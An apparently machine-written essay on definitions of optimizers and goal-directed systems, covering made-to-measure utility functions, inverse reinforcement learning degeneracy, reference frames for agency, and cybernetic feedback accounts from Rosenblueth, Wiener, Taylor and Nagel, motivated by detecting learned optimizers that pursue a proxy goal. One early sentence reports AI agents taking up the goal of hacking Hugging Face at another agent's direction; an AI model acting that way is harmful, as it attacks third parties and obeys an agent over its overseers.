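# Definitions of optimizing systems that count nearly everything as an optimizer, and how to test and repair them

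## What a definition of an optimizer is for, and how it comes to cover everything

In AI safety, an optimizer is a system that pushes some part of the world towards states that rank high according to some goal. A Go program, for instance, pushes the board towards positions in which it has won. Researchers use "agent" and "goal-directed system" in much the same sense, and they want definitions of all three terms that are exact enough to apply to an unfamiliar system. Many proposed definitions are based only on what a system does and, read literally, tend to cover rocks, bottle caps and thermostats as well.

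In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set out a practical reason for wanting a definition, which comes from machine learning. Engineers produce a neural network by running a training procedure, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The procedure searches through a vast number of possible networks for one that scores well on some measure, the reward. The resulting network may itself be running a search, choosing actions by how they score on a different measure that happened to match the reward during training. Outside training the two measures can diverge, and the network would then optimize for the wrong one. Filan wanted to be able to tell from a program's code whether it optimizes, so that nobody has to run a dangerous optimizer to find out. A test that counts even a bottle cap as an optimizer, because the cap keeps the water in, is useless for this purpose, since it would count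 every program as one too.

In 2026, *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, was still asking for precise definitions of goal and belief that could be used to measure an AI system's goals, or to establish that it has none. It cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after being given that goal by another AI agent rather than a human. For now, researchers can track agency through performance on benchmark tasks, for example by measuring a system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. This measure doesn't define what a goal is.

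### The basic terms

A utility function represents a goal formally by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a commuter would rather arrive late and dry than on time and soaked, their utility function gives the first outcome the higher number. An outcome can be a state, which is how things are at one moment, or a history, which is the whole course of events, including everything the system did. Much of the trouble discussed below comes from counting histories as outcomes. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it has observed, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey".

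An observer can check whether a system meets a behavioural definition from what the system does, or would do, without looking inside. A driving test is behavioural, since the examiner passes anyone who drives safely, whatever they are thinking. A mechanistic definition refers to a system's internal workings. For example, checking whether a car is electric means looking at its motor, however smoothly it drives.

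A definition can overgenerate, counting things it should not, or undergenerate, missing things it should count. A smoke alarm has the first fault if a shower sets it off, and the second if it stays silent while a cable smoulders in the wall. Behavioural definitions are prone to both. On undergeneration, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that external factors may keep a system from acting as it otherwise could, so a capable agent may achieve nothing in a particular environment. A chess player without a board, for example, wins no games. It is easy to fix either fault by making the other worse; a definition that nothing satisfies never overgenerates, but it misses every optimizer.

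### A goal made to measure

The central argument shows that every system perfectly maximizes some utility function, assuming only that the system behaves in some way. A system's policy specifies what it would do next after every possible course of events so far. Let U be a utility function over complete histories, with U(h) = 1 if the system follows its policy at every step of the history h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. Every system follows its own policy, so the history it produces has a utility of 1, which is the maximum. The system is therefore a perfect maximizer of U.

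A rock lies beside a path from Monday to Friday. Its policy has a single entry, which is to stay put whatever happens. U gives 1 to the history in which the rock stays put and 0 to histories in which it rolls away or hops onto the path. The rock therefore gets the highest possible score, and even a superintelligence with the same goal could do no better. Suppose a hiker might kick the rock on Wednesday. Then the policy needs a second entry ("if kicked, roll two metres"), and U gives 1 to the histories in which the rock lies still until a kick and rolls two metres after one. The rock follows this policy whether or not the hiker comes by, so every history that could result is worth 1 and the expected utility is also 1.

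For the construction to work, the system must earn no further reward after its first departure from the policy. Suppose instead that it earned one point for each action that agrees with the policy, and take a robot whose policy is to switch itself off at step 3. By following the policy, it earns three points and then nothing more. If it stays on at step 3, it loses one point, but it reaches four by agreeing with the policy at steps 4 and 5. The robot's actual behaviour would therefore be a mistake under this goal. If all reward stops after the first departure, staying on earns only two points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) has the condition in this form, with a reward every few steps if and only if the agent's history belongs to a chosen set. In the paper, the set holds the histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. The paper uses the construction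 to prove that, if any such histories exist, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all produce them. The proof doesn't depend on what is in the set, so it also works for the rock's week.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can read any system with outputs as if it were directed at a goal. Their examples include a broken thermostat whose goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, which it always does, and a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

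### A goal that is indifferent to everything

Research on inverse reinforcement learning also reached a similar result. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would make a given behaviour optimal. Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that this problem has no unique solution, even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour (recounted in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, which they called degeneracy and identified as the key difficulty.

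One member of the set is always there, and it is the reward function that pays zero everywhere. A system that gets nothing whatever it does cannot do better than it is doing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition in a form that makes this visible. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and γ a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. Let P be the table of probabilities with which the observed policy leads from each state to each other state, and Q the same table for some alternative action. With I for the identity matrix, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action,

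(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to a system that follows its policy. The factor (P − Q) compares where the policy leads next with where the alternative would lead. If R is zero, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy in any environment. A constant reward gives the same result, because every state then has the same value and the difference is zero.

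Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward as a candidate. An agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a real goal, so a procedure guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent must sometimes misjudge the one with a goal. A behavioural definition therefore has to classify two systems the same way if they have the same policy in all circumstances, whatever goes on inside them.

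A goal can be empty in this way without being zero everywhere. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward function "trivial" on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, and a goal is trivial in this sense for any system that can't affect how well the goal is met. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses stones that crave cheese as a problem case for behavioural definitions. No stone can affect the supply of cheese, so each one serves its craving as well as any stone could and therefore meets such a definition.

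The two routes meet in the case of a system that acts at random. If a device flips a coin at every step, any sequence of heads and tails agrees with its policy. The made-to-measure goal then gives 1 to all of them and has turned into a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put both routes into one short proof. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, rationally or not. Three such pairs fit every deterministic policy:

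- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless;
- a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the best-paid action;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the worst-paid action.

On these readings, the rock is indifferent, perfect at lying still, or as bad as possible at a goal that penalises lying still. They also prove more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. So if a definition allows for incompetence, the rock could have any goal and be very bad at achieving it. But a definition has to allow for some incompetence, because one that requires flawless play excludes every Go player who has ever lost a game.

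### What follows from this

The existence of a goal that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system is an optimizer, because such a goal always exists, whether or not the system is one. The goal doesn't help predict the system's behaviour either. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* discusses a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitches and 0 to all others, but nobody could use this function to predict the next twitch, because they would have to know the twitches before writing it down.

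That comment was a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had used the made-to-measure goal against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which say roughly that anyone who does not act as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function is open to sure losses. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea ends up with tea again and is three pence poorer. The argument concludes that a very capable AI should look like a maximizer of expected utility, and so should pursue its goal in the dangerous ways people fear. Shah objects that everything looks like such a maximizer if utility may depend on histories, since the tea drinker may value the sequence of swaps enough to pay a penny for each. This is logically correct, and the reply to Shah grants it, but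 it doesn't rule out arguments that add a premise. For instance, engineers often train AI systems by grading the results they achieve, and such training selects against a preference for wasteful cycles. The conclusion then depends on this fact about training, which the theorems do not establish.

A stricter definition can still exclude some systems. For example, a caretaker in a two-room building can stay or cross to the other room at each step, and always crosses. Suppose the definition permits only goals that assign a value to the room the caretaker is in, and rules out trivial goals. If both rooms have the same value, every policy does equally well, so the goal is trivial. If one room is worth more, the best policy is to go there and stay. No permitted goal fits the caretaker's crossing back and forth, so these two modest restrictions are enough to exclude the caretaker.

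It may not deserve to fail, since a night watchman on patrol moves in the same way and has a reason to. He would count as an optimizer if the state included the time since each room was last checked. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that the state can encode the whole history, and then every tailor-made goal is allowed again. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves, in a more general setting, that restrictions of this kind do exclude something, because some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the present situation. That result, however, concerns tasks such as "any of these policies is acceptable". A single fixed policy that responds only to the present state still has a tailor-made reward, as long as the reward can depend on the action taken.

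A definition can be made stricter in several ways. It can restrict which goals count, for instance to simple ones, so that "whatever the rock does" no longer qualifies. It can require the system to bring about more of the goal than would occur by chance or in the system's absence. It can also hold the goal fixed while varying the circumstances. A rock whose supposed goal is to stay by the path fails this test when somebody carries it away. The definition can allow talk of goals only where it works better than a rival description, such as the plain physics of a heavy object. Or it can require a particular internal mechanism, such as a search over options, rather than relying on behaviour alone.

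## Setting up the test: the frame, the standard cases and the procedure

Most definitions of an optimizer sound reasonable until somebody applies them to a particular object. Anyone can do this in five steps:

1. Fix the frame, which is the set of choices an observer makes before judging a system, such as where the system ends and what counts as a goal.
2. Write the definition out with every "some" and "all" in view. Note who picks the goal, the baseline (what the system's results are compared with) and the state space (all the states the observer is prepared to tell apart).
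3. Look for the cheapest goal with which a dull system passes.
4. Look for real optimizers that fail.
5. Decide whether the verdict is a yes or no, or a degree.

### Fixing the frame

Abel and colleagues build on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. Their main example is a thermostat, with a working version and a broken one that always sets the room to 20 degrees.

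The boundary determines which object is being tested. It could enclose the thermostat alone, the thermostat and the heater, or both of these and the engineers who designed them. In an example that Abel and colleagues borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which counts as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Moving the boundary can change whether a system passes the test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat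 together with its design process is an agent.

The source of an action is just as hard to pin down. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To sort such cases, an observer needs a causal model, a list of variables with arrows showing what affects what, and the result depends on which variables are included. If a model of the thermostat includes only the room's temperature and the heater, the thermostat is missing, and the room's temperature simply affects its own heating. Adding a variable for the switch gives the thermostat an action it can be the source of. If the model also includes the dial and the tenant who turns it, the tenant may count as the source instead.

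The observer also needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, since otherwise the broken thermostat counts as a complete success at setting 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues mention several candidates, including a preference for simple explanations and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to ask whether it is useful to describe the system in terms of goals. For the two thermostats, wording the goal more carefully is enough. Both do equally well if the goal is 20 degrees and the dial happens to point to 20, but if the goal is the temperature on the dial, turning the dial to 17 shows the difference.

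That leaves adaptation, which can be judged by a generous or a strict standard. On the generous standard, a system adapts if its output changes with its input. The working thermostat then adapts every time it switches the heater on, but so does a rock that rolls when kicked. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses a stricter standard, on which the rule the system follows must itself change with the system's own earlier activity. This excludes ordinary thermostats, because their rule never changes. The broken thermostat fails both standards because it does the same thing whatever it senses. A frame that allows any goal can therefore still exclude the broken thermostat by requiring adaptation.

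### Who picks what

Whether a system counts as an optimizer can depend solely on the order of "some" and "all" in the definition. A definition might require that there is some goal the system reaches in all circumstances. With the order reversed, it requires only that in all circumstances there is some goal the system reaches. A rock that somebody carries from a path to a garden trivially meets the reversed version, because its goal can change from lying by the path to lying in the garden. The first version at least requires the judge to name one goal and keep to it.

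It also matters who chooses the goal. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats the goal as something the observer imposes, and notes that another observer might attribute different goals to the same system. For a robot observed by its designer, the goal is part of the specification. For an organism observed by a biologist, the goal may stand in for a hypothesis about the organism's evolution. Both observers have a reason for their choice that doesn't come from the behaviour they are about to judge. A judge who chooses the goal after watching the system has no such reason, and can always choose one that fits what the system did.

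Some definitions let the judge choose the system's beliefs as well, which gives even more freedom. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as if it were trying to maximize the probability that some success occurs at least once. The environment attributed to the system need not resemble the real one. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour, meaning one without an element of chance, some combination of goal and environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. This is the made-to-measure goal again, built into an imagined environment where any departure from the actual behaviour rules out success. Requiring a unique best behaviour therefore excludes the goal that is indifferent to everything, but every deterministic system still passes with another goal. They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for the idea that an observer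 could recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

The choice of state space can matter just as much. In his essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a larger set of starting states, despite disturbances. He denies that a billiard table with moving balls is such a system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. He is right if a state consists only of the balls' positions. But if states also include the balls' speeds, "every ball at rest" is a small target that the table reaches from any start and after any nudge. Whether the table counts as an optimizing system therefore depends on which target the judge has in mind. The choice of baseline can mislead in a similar way. A liver looks very good at earning money if we compare a person with the same person without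 a liver.

### Cheap passes and unfair failures

Starting with the emptiest goals saves time when looking for a trivial one. The first to test is a constant goal, which everything satisfies equally. The second is a goal that the system has reached before it does anything. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* contains an example of the second kind. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule about neighbouring cells determines what happens next. The paper calls a pattern of cells robust for a property if the pattern brings the property about in every context from a chosen set. It then takes an arbitrary pattern and chooses a property that holds from the start, whatever surrounds the pattern, so the pattern is robust for that property in all possible contexts.

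The same search is worth repeating on a repaired definition. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from the fact that everything in a causal model is an agent if its utility function may be constant. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule for acting differs between at least two contexts. A rock that responds to kicks in the same way everywhere fails this condition. A wooden door that sticks in damp climates passes, because it responds to a push differently in a dry climate. The door still has a constant utility function, because the condition restricts its behaviour and not its goal. Anyone who wants to exclude the door has to add that the goal must not be constant, and then repeat the search with the next simplest goal.

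We can test for failures in the other direction with cases where people are clearly trying to achieve something but their results don't show it. The simplest cause is bad luck, as when the best poker player at the table gets terrible cards. Mistaken beliefs are more troublesome. In one reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Alice loves paintings and regularly presses a button that, according to all the evidence she has ever had, creates them. The button actually destroys paintings, so a definition that looks only at results would count her as optimizing for their destruction. The post itself, by Daniel Filan, uses the example of a Go player whom a stronger player is ready to replace, so his side would do better without him.

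A definition can also miss machines. Kenton and colleagues say that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent on their account, but the learned policy generally is not, because it no longer changes once training ends. A program that plays excellent Go with a fixed policy would therefore not count as an agent. They accept this and recommend including the process that created a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour, but that may be hard for a user who has only the finished program.

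The last step is to decide whether the verdict should be yes or no or a matter of degree. Abel and colleagues treat agency as yes or no, since a system that lacks any of the four properties lacks agency, though they leave room for a graded account. Flint prefers degrees. He counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak case of optimization, and the ball together with a robot whose goal is to get it there as a stronger one, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Degrees make some odd verdicts harmless, since it doesn't matter that the rock scores 0.01 if the Go player scores 0.9. But the ranking then has to be right, and anyone who wants to know whether a program is safe to run still needs a threshold.

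### The seven standard cases

Each case isolates one way in which a definition can go wrong.

- The rock tests whether staying as it is can count as reaching a goal, and the expected verdict is no.
- The bottle cap tests whether it is enough to make an outcome much more likely, since water stays in a capped bottle, and the expected verdict is again no.
- The liver tests whether a part takes on the goals of the whole, since its owner could earn nothing without it, and the expected verdict is that it does not optimize a bank balance.
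- The ball in a valley tests whether it is enough to end up in the same place from many starting points, and here the authors who discuss the case tend towards a weak yes, against many people's intuition.
- The empty Game of Life board tests whether recovering from disturbances is enough when there is nothing on the board to do the recovering, and the usual verdict is no.
- The thermostat tests whether simple feedback is enough, and most people would say that it is not.
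- The Go player who is trying to win, and who imagines the results of various moves before choosing one, tests whether the definition recognises a clear optimizer, so the expected verdict is yes.

The ball in a valley is the most instructive of the disputed cases. *Defining optimization*, a page about the search for a formal definition, notes that most attempts would count any system that settles into a particular state or cycle. It accepts this consequence but grants that people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, and it looks for the interesting optimizers among agents. Part of the disagreement is about where to draw the system's boundary, since Flint counts the ball and the valley together as an optimizing system, which doesn't imply that the ball wants to reach the bottom.

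*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because small clumps of live cells on it die out and leave it empty again. It later dropped this classification because such clumps also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would count. One commenter was happy to count them all and proposed instead separating parts of the board that don't affect each other.

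The dispute about thermostats is much older. McGregor and colleagues report that a standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig counts thermostats as agents, while the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas refuse to. McGregor's group thinks thermostats are worth studying either way, since even a sceptic can ask in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent. Flint rejects the question about the liver. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is orbiting, and would ask only whether the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system. The Go player is controversial only when the stronger replacement is waiting. The reply that introduced Alice also argues that a player who cared only about his side's victory ought to let the replacement play.

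These disputes affect how much weight each case should get. A definition that counts the rock or the bottle cap, or misses the ordinary Go player, is wrong. Counting the ball or the thermostat is defensible, as long as whoever proposes the definition says so beforehand and accepts the consequences.

### A trial run

On a deliberately naive definition, an optimizer is a system that reliably brings about some state. In the frame used here, the boundary goes around whatever the case needs, such as the cap with its bottle or the ball with its valley. Any state or set of states may be a goal, and the system doesn't have to adapt. A system meets the definition if there is some set of states T in which it ends up on nearly all occasions. The judge picks T, and there is no baseline.

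The easiest choice of T is the set of all states, which lets every system pass. Forbidding only that set would not fix the definition, because each case also passes with a narrower target that sounds reasonable.

| Case | A target with which it passes | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | It lies by the path | No |
| Bottle cap | The water is in the bottle | No |
| Liver | Its owner is able to earn money | No |
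| Ball in a valley | The ball is at the bottom | Disputed, often a weak yes |
| Empty board | The board is empty | Usually no |
| Thermostat | The room is at the temperature on the dial | Disputed, usually no |
| Go player | The game is over | Yes |

The naive definition correctly counts the Go player as an optimizer, but for a bad reason, since the game is also over when he loses. If T is the set of positions in which he has won, a keen amateur who wins four games in ten doesn't count, because he doesn't reach T reliably. The definition therefore counts too many systems as optimizers when the judge may choose any target, and too few when the target is what the player really wants. Making the definition a matter of degree worsens the problem. If the score is the share of occasions on which the system ends up in T, the undisturbed rock scores 100 per cent and the amateur 40 per cent.

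### Does a frame make the verdict arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of a system. This objection would be hard to answer if the choices were arbitrary, but the four claims show only that many systems allow more than one plausible choice and that the verdict can change with the choice. Some choices may still be better than others, and it may still be possible to measure goal-directedness objectively.

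Speed is relative to a frame too. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and travels at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once the frame is fixed, everyone who measures the speed gets the same answer. Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat likewise depends on whether the boundary includes the designers, but for either boundary there is a fact about what would change if a cooler replaced the heater.

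The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and agency has no such general rules. Jørgensen and colleagues provide something similar for part of the problem. One of their examples is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither is maximizing the actual reward, yet the pair behaves as if it were. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this with a formal test of whether a coarse causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. The model with a single reward-maximizing agent passes, so both descriptions are correct and are related in a definite way.

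Consistency alone is a weaker defence of a frame. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of its internal states as beliefs. The beliefs must update on new evidence as probability theory requires, and the actions must be the best ones given the beliefs and the goal. These requirements exclude many interpretations, so the choice of interpretation is, in their words, "not completely arbitrary", but they may not exclude many systems. In the related framework of McGregor and colleagues, every system has at least one consistent interpretation, though possibly a trivial one, and they acknowledge that they can't yet say which interpretations are better.

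So a frame needs a further reason. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle. If it does, the choice is no longer arbitrary. The purpose of the inquiry can also be a reason. Someone predicting what an installed thermostat will do after the heater is replaced should draw the boundary around the device, while someone predicting what the manufacturer will sell next year should include the designers.

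A frame becomes arbitrary if the judge changes it from case to case. For example, a judge could defend the naive definition by requiring adaptation of the bottle cap but not of the Go player. The judge should therefore set the standards for goals and adaptation, and a rule for drawing boundaries, before trying the first case, and apply them to all seven. If two defensible frames give different verdicts on a case, the judge should report both verdicts and the frame used for each.

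## Defining purpose by feedback: thermostats, torpedoes and pendulums

A definition can try to exclude rocks and bottle caps by requiring that a system correct its own errors. This idea came from wartime engineering. In the early 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell got there. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. They wanted to describe teleology, meaning goal-directed behaviour, in the same terms for a cat and a torpedo, using only inputs and outputs.

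### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in an object that an outsider can detect as behaviour, and then narrow this down in four steps:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it controls stays outside it.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
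- Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal change it along the way. A snake's strike has none, because it is over before the snake could react to what it sees.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal is going to be. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

They call purposeful behaviour with feedback "teleological", but they deny that all machines have purposes. A roulette wheel is designed to be random, a clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, and a gun can be fired at nothing in particular. A target-seeking torpedo, however, has a built-in purpose. They admit that their definition of purpose is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because when people lift a glass of water, they choose the goal and the individual muscle movements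 follow.

The essay isn't quite consistent about feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also treats the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful action, but only teleological behaviour goes on responding to such signals. That fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not another of the essay's examples, a machine set to hit a lamp although it can't detect light.

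### Correcting an error

In negative feedback, a system's distance from its goal controls its behavior in a way that reduces that distance. A common kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. When the room cools below the temperature on the dial, the strip bends back far enough to close an electrical contact, and the heater comes on. When the room is warm again, the contact opens and the heater turns off. The temperature keeps drifting a little above and below the setting. According to *The Things We Do*, the ancient inventor Ktesibios used negative feedback to keep the water in his water clock at a constant level, much as a modern flush toilet does.

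A torpedo that listens for a ship's engines can compare the sound on its left with the sound on its right and turn towards the louder side. Its error is the angle between its course and the direction of the ship. In the simplest case the correction is proportional to the error:

u = −ke

Here e is the error, u the correction and k a positive number for how strongly the system reacts. The minus sign makes the feedback negative. If the torpedo corrects its course once a second, each correction leaves an error of (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. With k = 2.5, it becomes −6 and then 9, so the torpedo swings further each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare the machine to patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as they bring a glass of water to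 their mouth. The patients plainly have a purpose, so a definition that required success would exclude them.

Whether feedback is negative depends on the whole loop, since if a cooler replaced the heater, the error would grow. The system's boundary therefore has to include the heater and the room, and a thermostat still in its box has no feedback.

Commentators disagree about whether this kind of definition is behavioural. Nahas stresses that the 1943 essay defines feedback by inputs and outputs alone, while Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* groups the essay with accounts that rely on a system's internal causal structure. An observer can often detect feedback from the outside, by turning a thermostat's dial or moving a torpedo's target and watching the response. But a pendulum also responds to being moved, even though no part of it measures anything.

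### Taylor's objection and the reply

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition gives almost any object a purpose, because the terms "final condition" and "correlation" are too broad. Every object ends up somewhere, and it then stands in some definite relation to other things. A wind-up clock, for example, is supposed to have no goal, but its behaviour is active because it runs on energy stored in its own spring. If it runs down and stops at ten past four, its final condition has a definite correlation in time with everything else that happened then. One can therefore interpret the clock as directed at stopping at ten past four, which is another made-to-measure goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could single out the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

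The objection is strongest against the broad class of purposeful behaviour. The clock is not teleological in the narrower sense, because no signal from its supposed goal, ten past four, corrects it. But the narrower sense still presupposes a goal for the signals to come from, and Taylor objected to the definition of a goal.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor mainly by arguing that observers recognise a purpose from behaviour. Suppose a car follows a man down a road as if to run him over. *The Things We Do* quotes their claim that the analysis of the car's behaviour would be the same whether a human or a set of mechanical controls was steering. This is a good argument against denying machines a purpose merely because they are machines, but it doesn't help with the clock, where the question is which of many final conditions to call the goal.

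The reply also widened the definition. As Nahas points out, Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. There was a reason to allow it, since a soaring buzzard, though passive, may well be looking for a mouse. But a compass needle pushed aside swings back to north on the energy of the push, just as a pendulum swings back to the bottom of its arc. Rosenblueth and Wiener had dropped the energy requirement that kept pendulums out.

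They also criticized Taylor for offering no account of his own. He accepted the criticism in a rejoinder and proposed that behaviour is purposeful if it comes from a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Both the desire and the belief may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also noted that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. He thought the cybernetic view was old, because the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed nearly the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat as an example.

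Taylor's account excludes the clock and the compass, but it is less clear whether it excludes the torpedo. If sitting down is enough to show a belief about a chair, steering towards a decoy may be enough to show a belief about a ship. Daniel Dennett later attributed beliefs even to thermostats. Nahas agrees with Taylor's general complaint and argues that a goal must belong to an agent, which in the case of a torpedo means the people who build and fire it.

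### The pendulum and Nagel's repair

In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in lectures in 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for one account of goal-directedness that would cover people, organs and machines. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel rejected definitions based on intentions because a tadpole that develops into a frog has none. He also rejected definitions based on an internal program, such as a genetic one. He argued that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal, and that nobody can see the program when judging whether an animal is pursuing something. Okasha finds the last point weak, since how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed.

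Nagel's own definition starts from two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within limits. His main example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys adjust how much water they remove, and the muscles how much they release, depending on how much the blood contains.

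A pendulum has both features too. It comes to rest at the bottom from any starting angle, and returns there after a gust of wind. If the bob has mass m and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of −mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles this is nearly −mgθ, which has the same form as the torpedo's correction, with k = mg. A marble in a bowl behaves similarly. Nagel conceded that his two features are present in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and that a concept covering them all would be superfluous.

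He therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at that moment. On the reading most relevant here, the disturbance alone must not determine the correction. For a pendulum at 10 degrees, the laws of nature fix the restoring force at about 0.17 times the weight of the bob. But when a room is at 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20, those laws allow the heater to be either on or off, and it is on because somebody wired it to the thermostat.

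Andrew Woodfield objected that the heater's state in a working thermostat does depend on the temperature, so the condition, taken literally, excludes systems it should include. Nagel answered in 1977 that we should ignore any dependence the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. When the governor isn't connected to the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

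Bedau replies that one can take a bowl apart too. Once it is shattered, the marble's position no longer produces a force towards the centre. The bowl's shape does the same job as the thermostat's wiring, and basic physics supports this. In a shallow bowl, the sideways force on the marble is roughly its weight times the slope beneath it, and the bowl's maker can choose any slope. In a flat dish there is no force, and on an upturned bowl the marble rolls away. So the laws of nature don't determine the correcting force on the marble either, and Nagel's revised condition fails to exclude it.

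Other readings of the condition also fail. If it requires two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the band's length varies with the temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet meets it. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles don't meet it, since each responds only to the blood. Adding complexity doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and this pendulum has no more of a goal than a plain one.

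The source of the energy separates the main cases better than independence does. The push that moves a marble up the side of a bowl also supplies the energy for its return, whereas the draught that chills a room doesn't supply the heat that warms it again. This test is the 1943 requirement that behaviour be active. It still excludes the soaring buzzard, though, and a thermostat without its heater only switches energy supplied from elsewhere.

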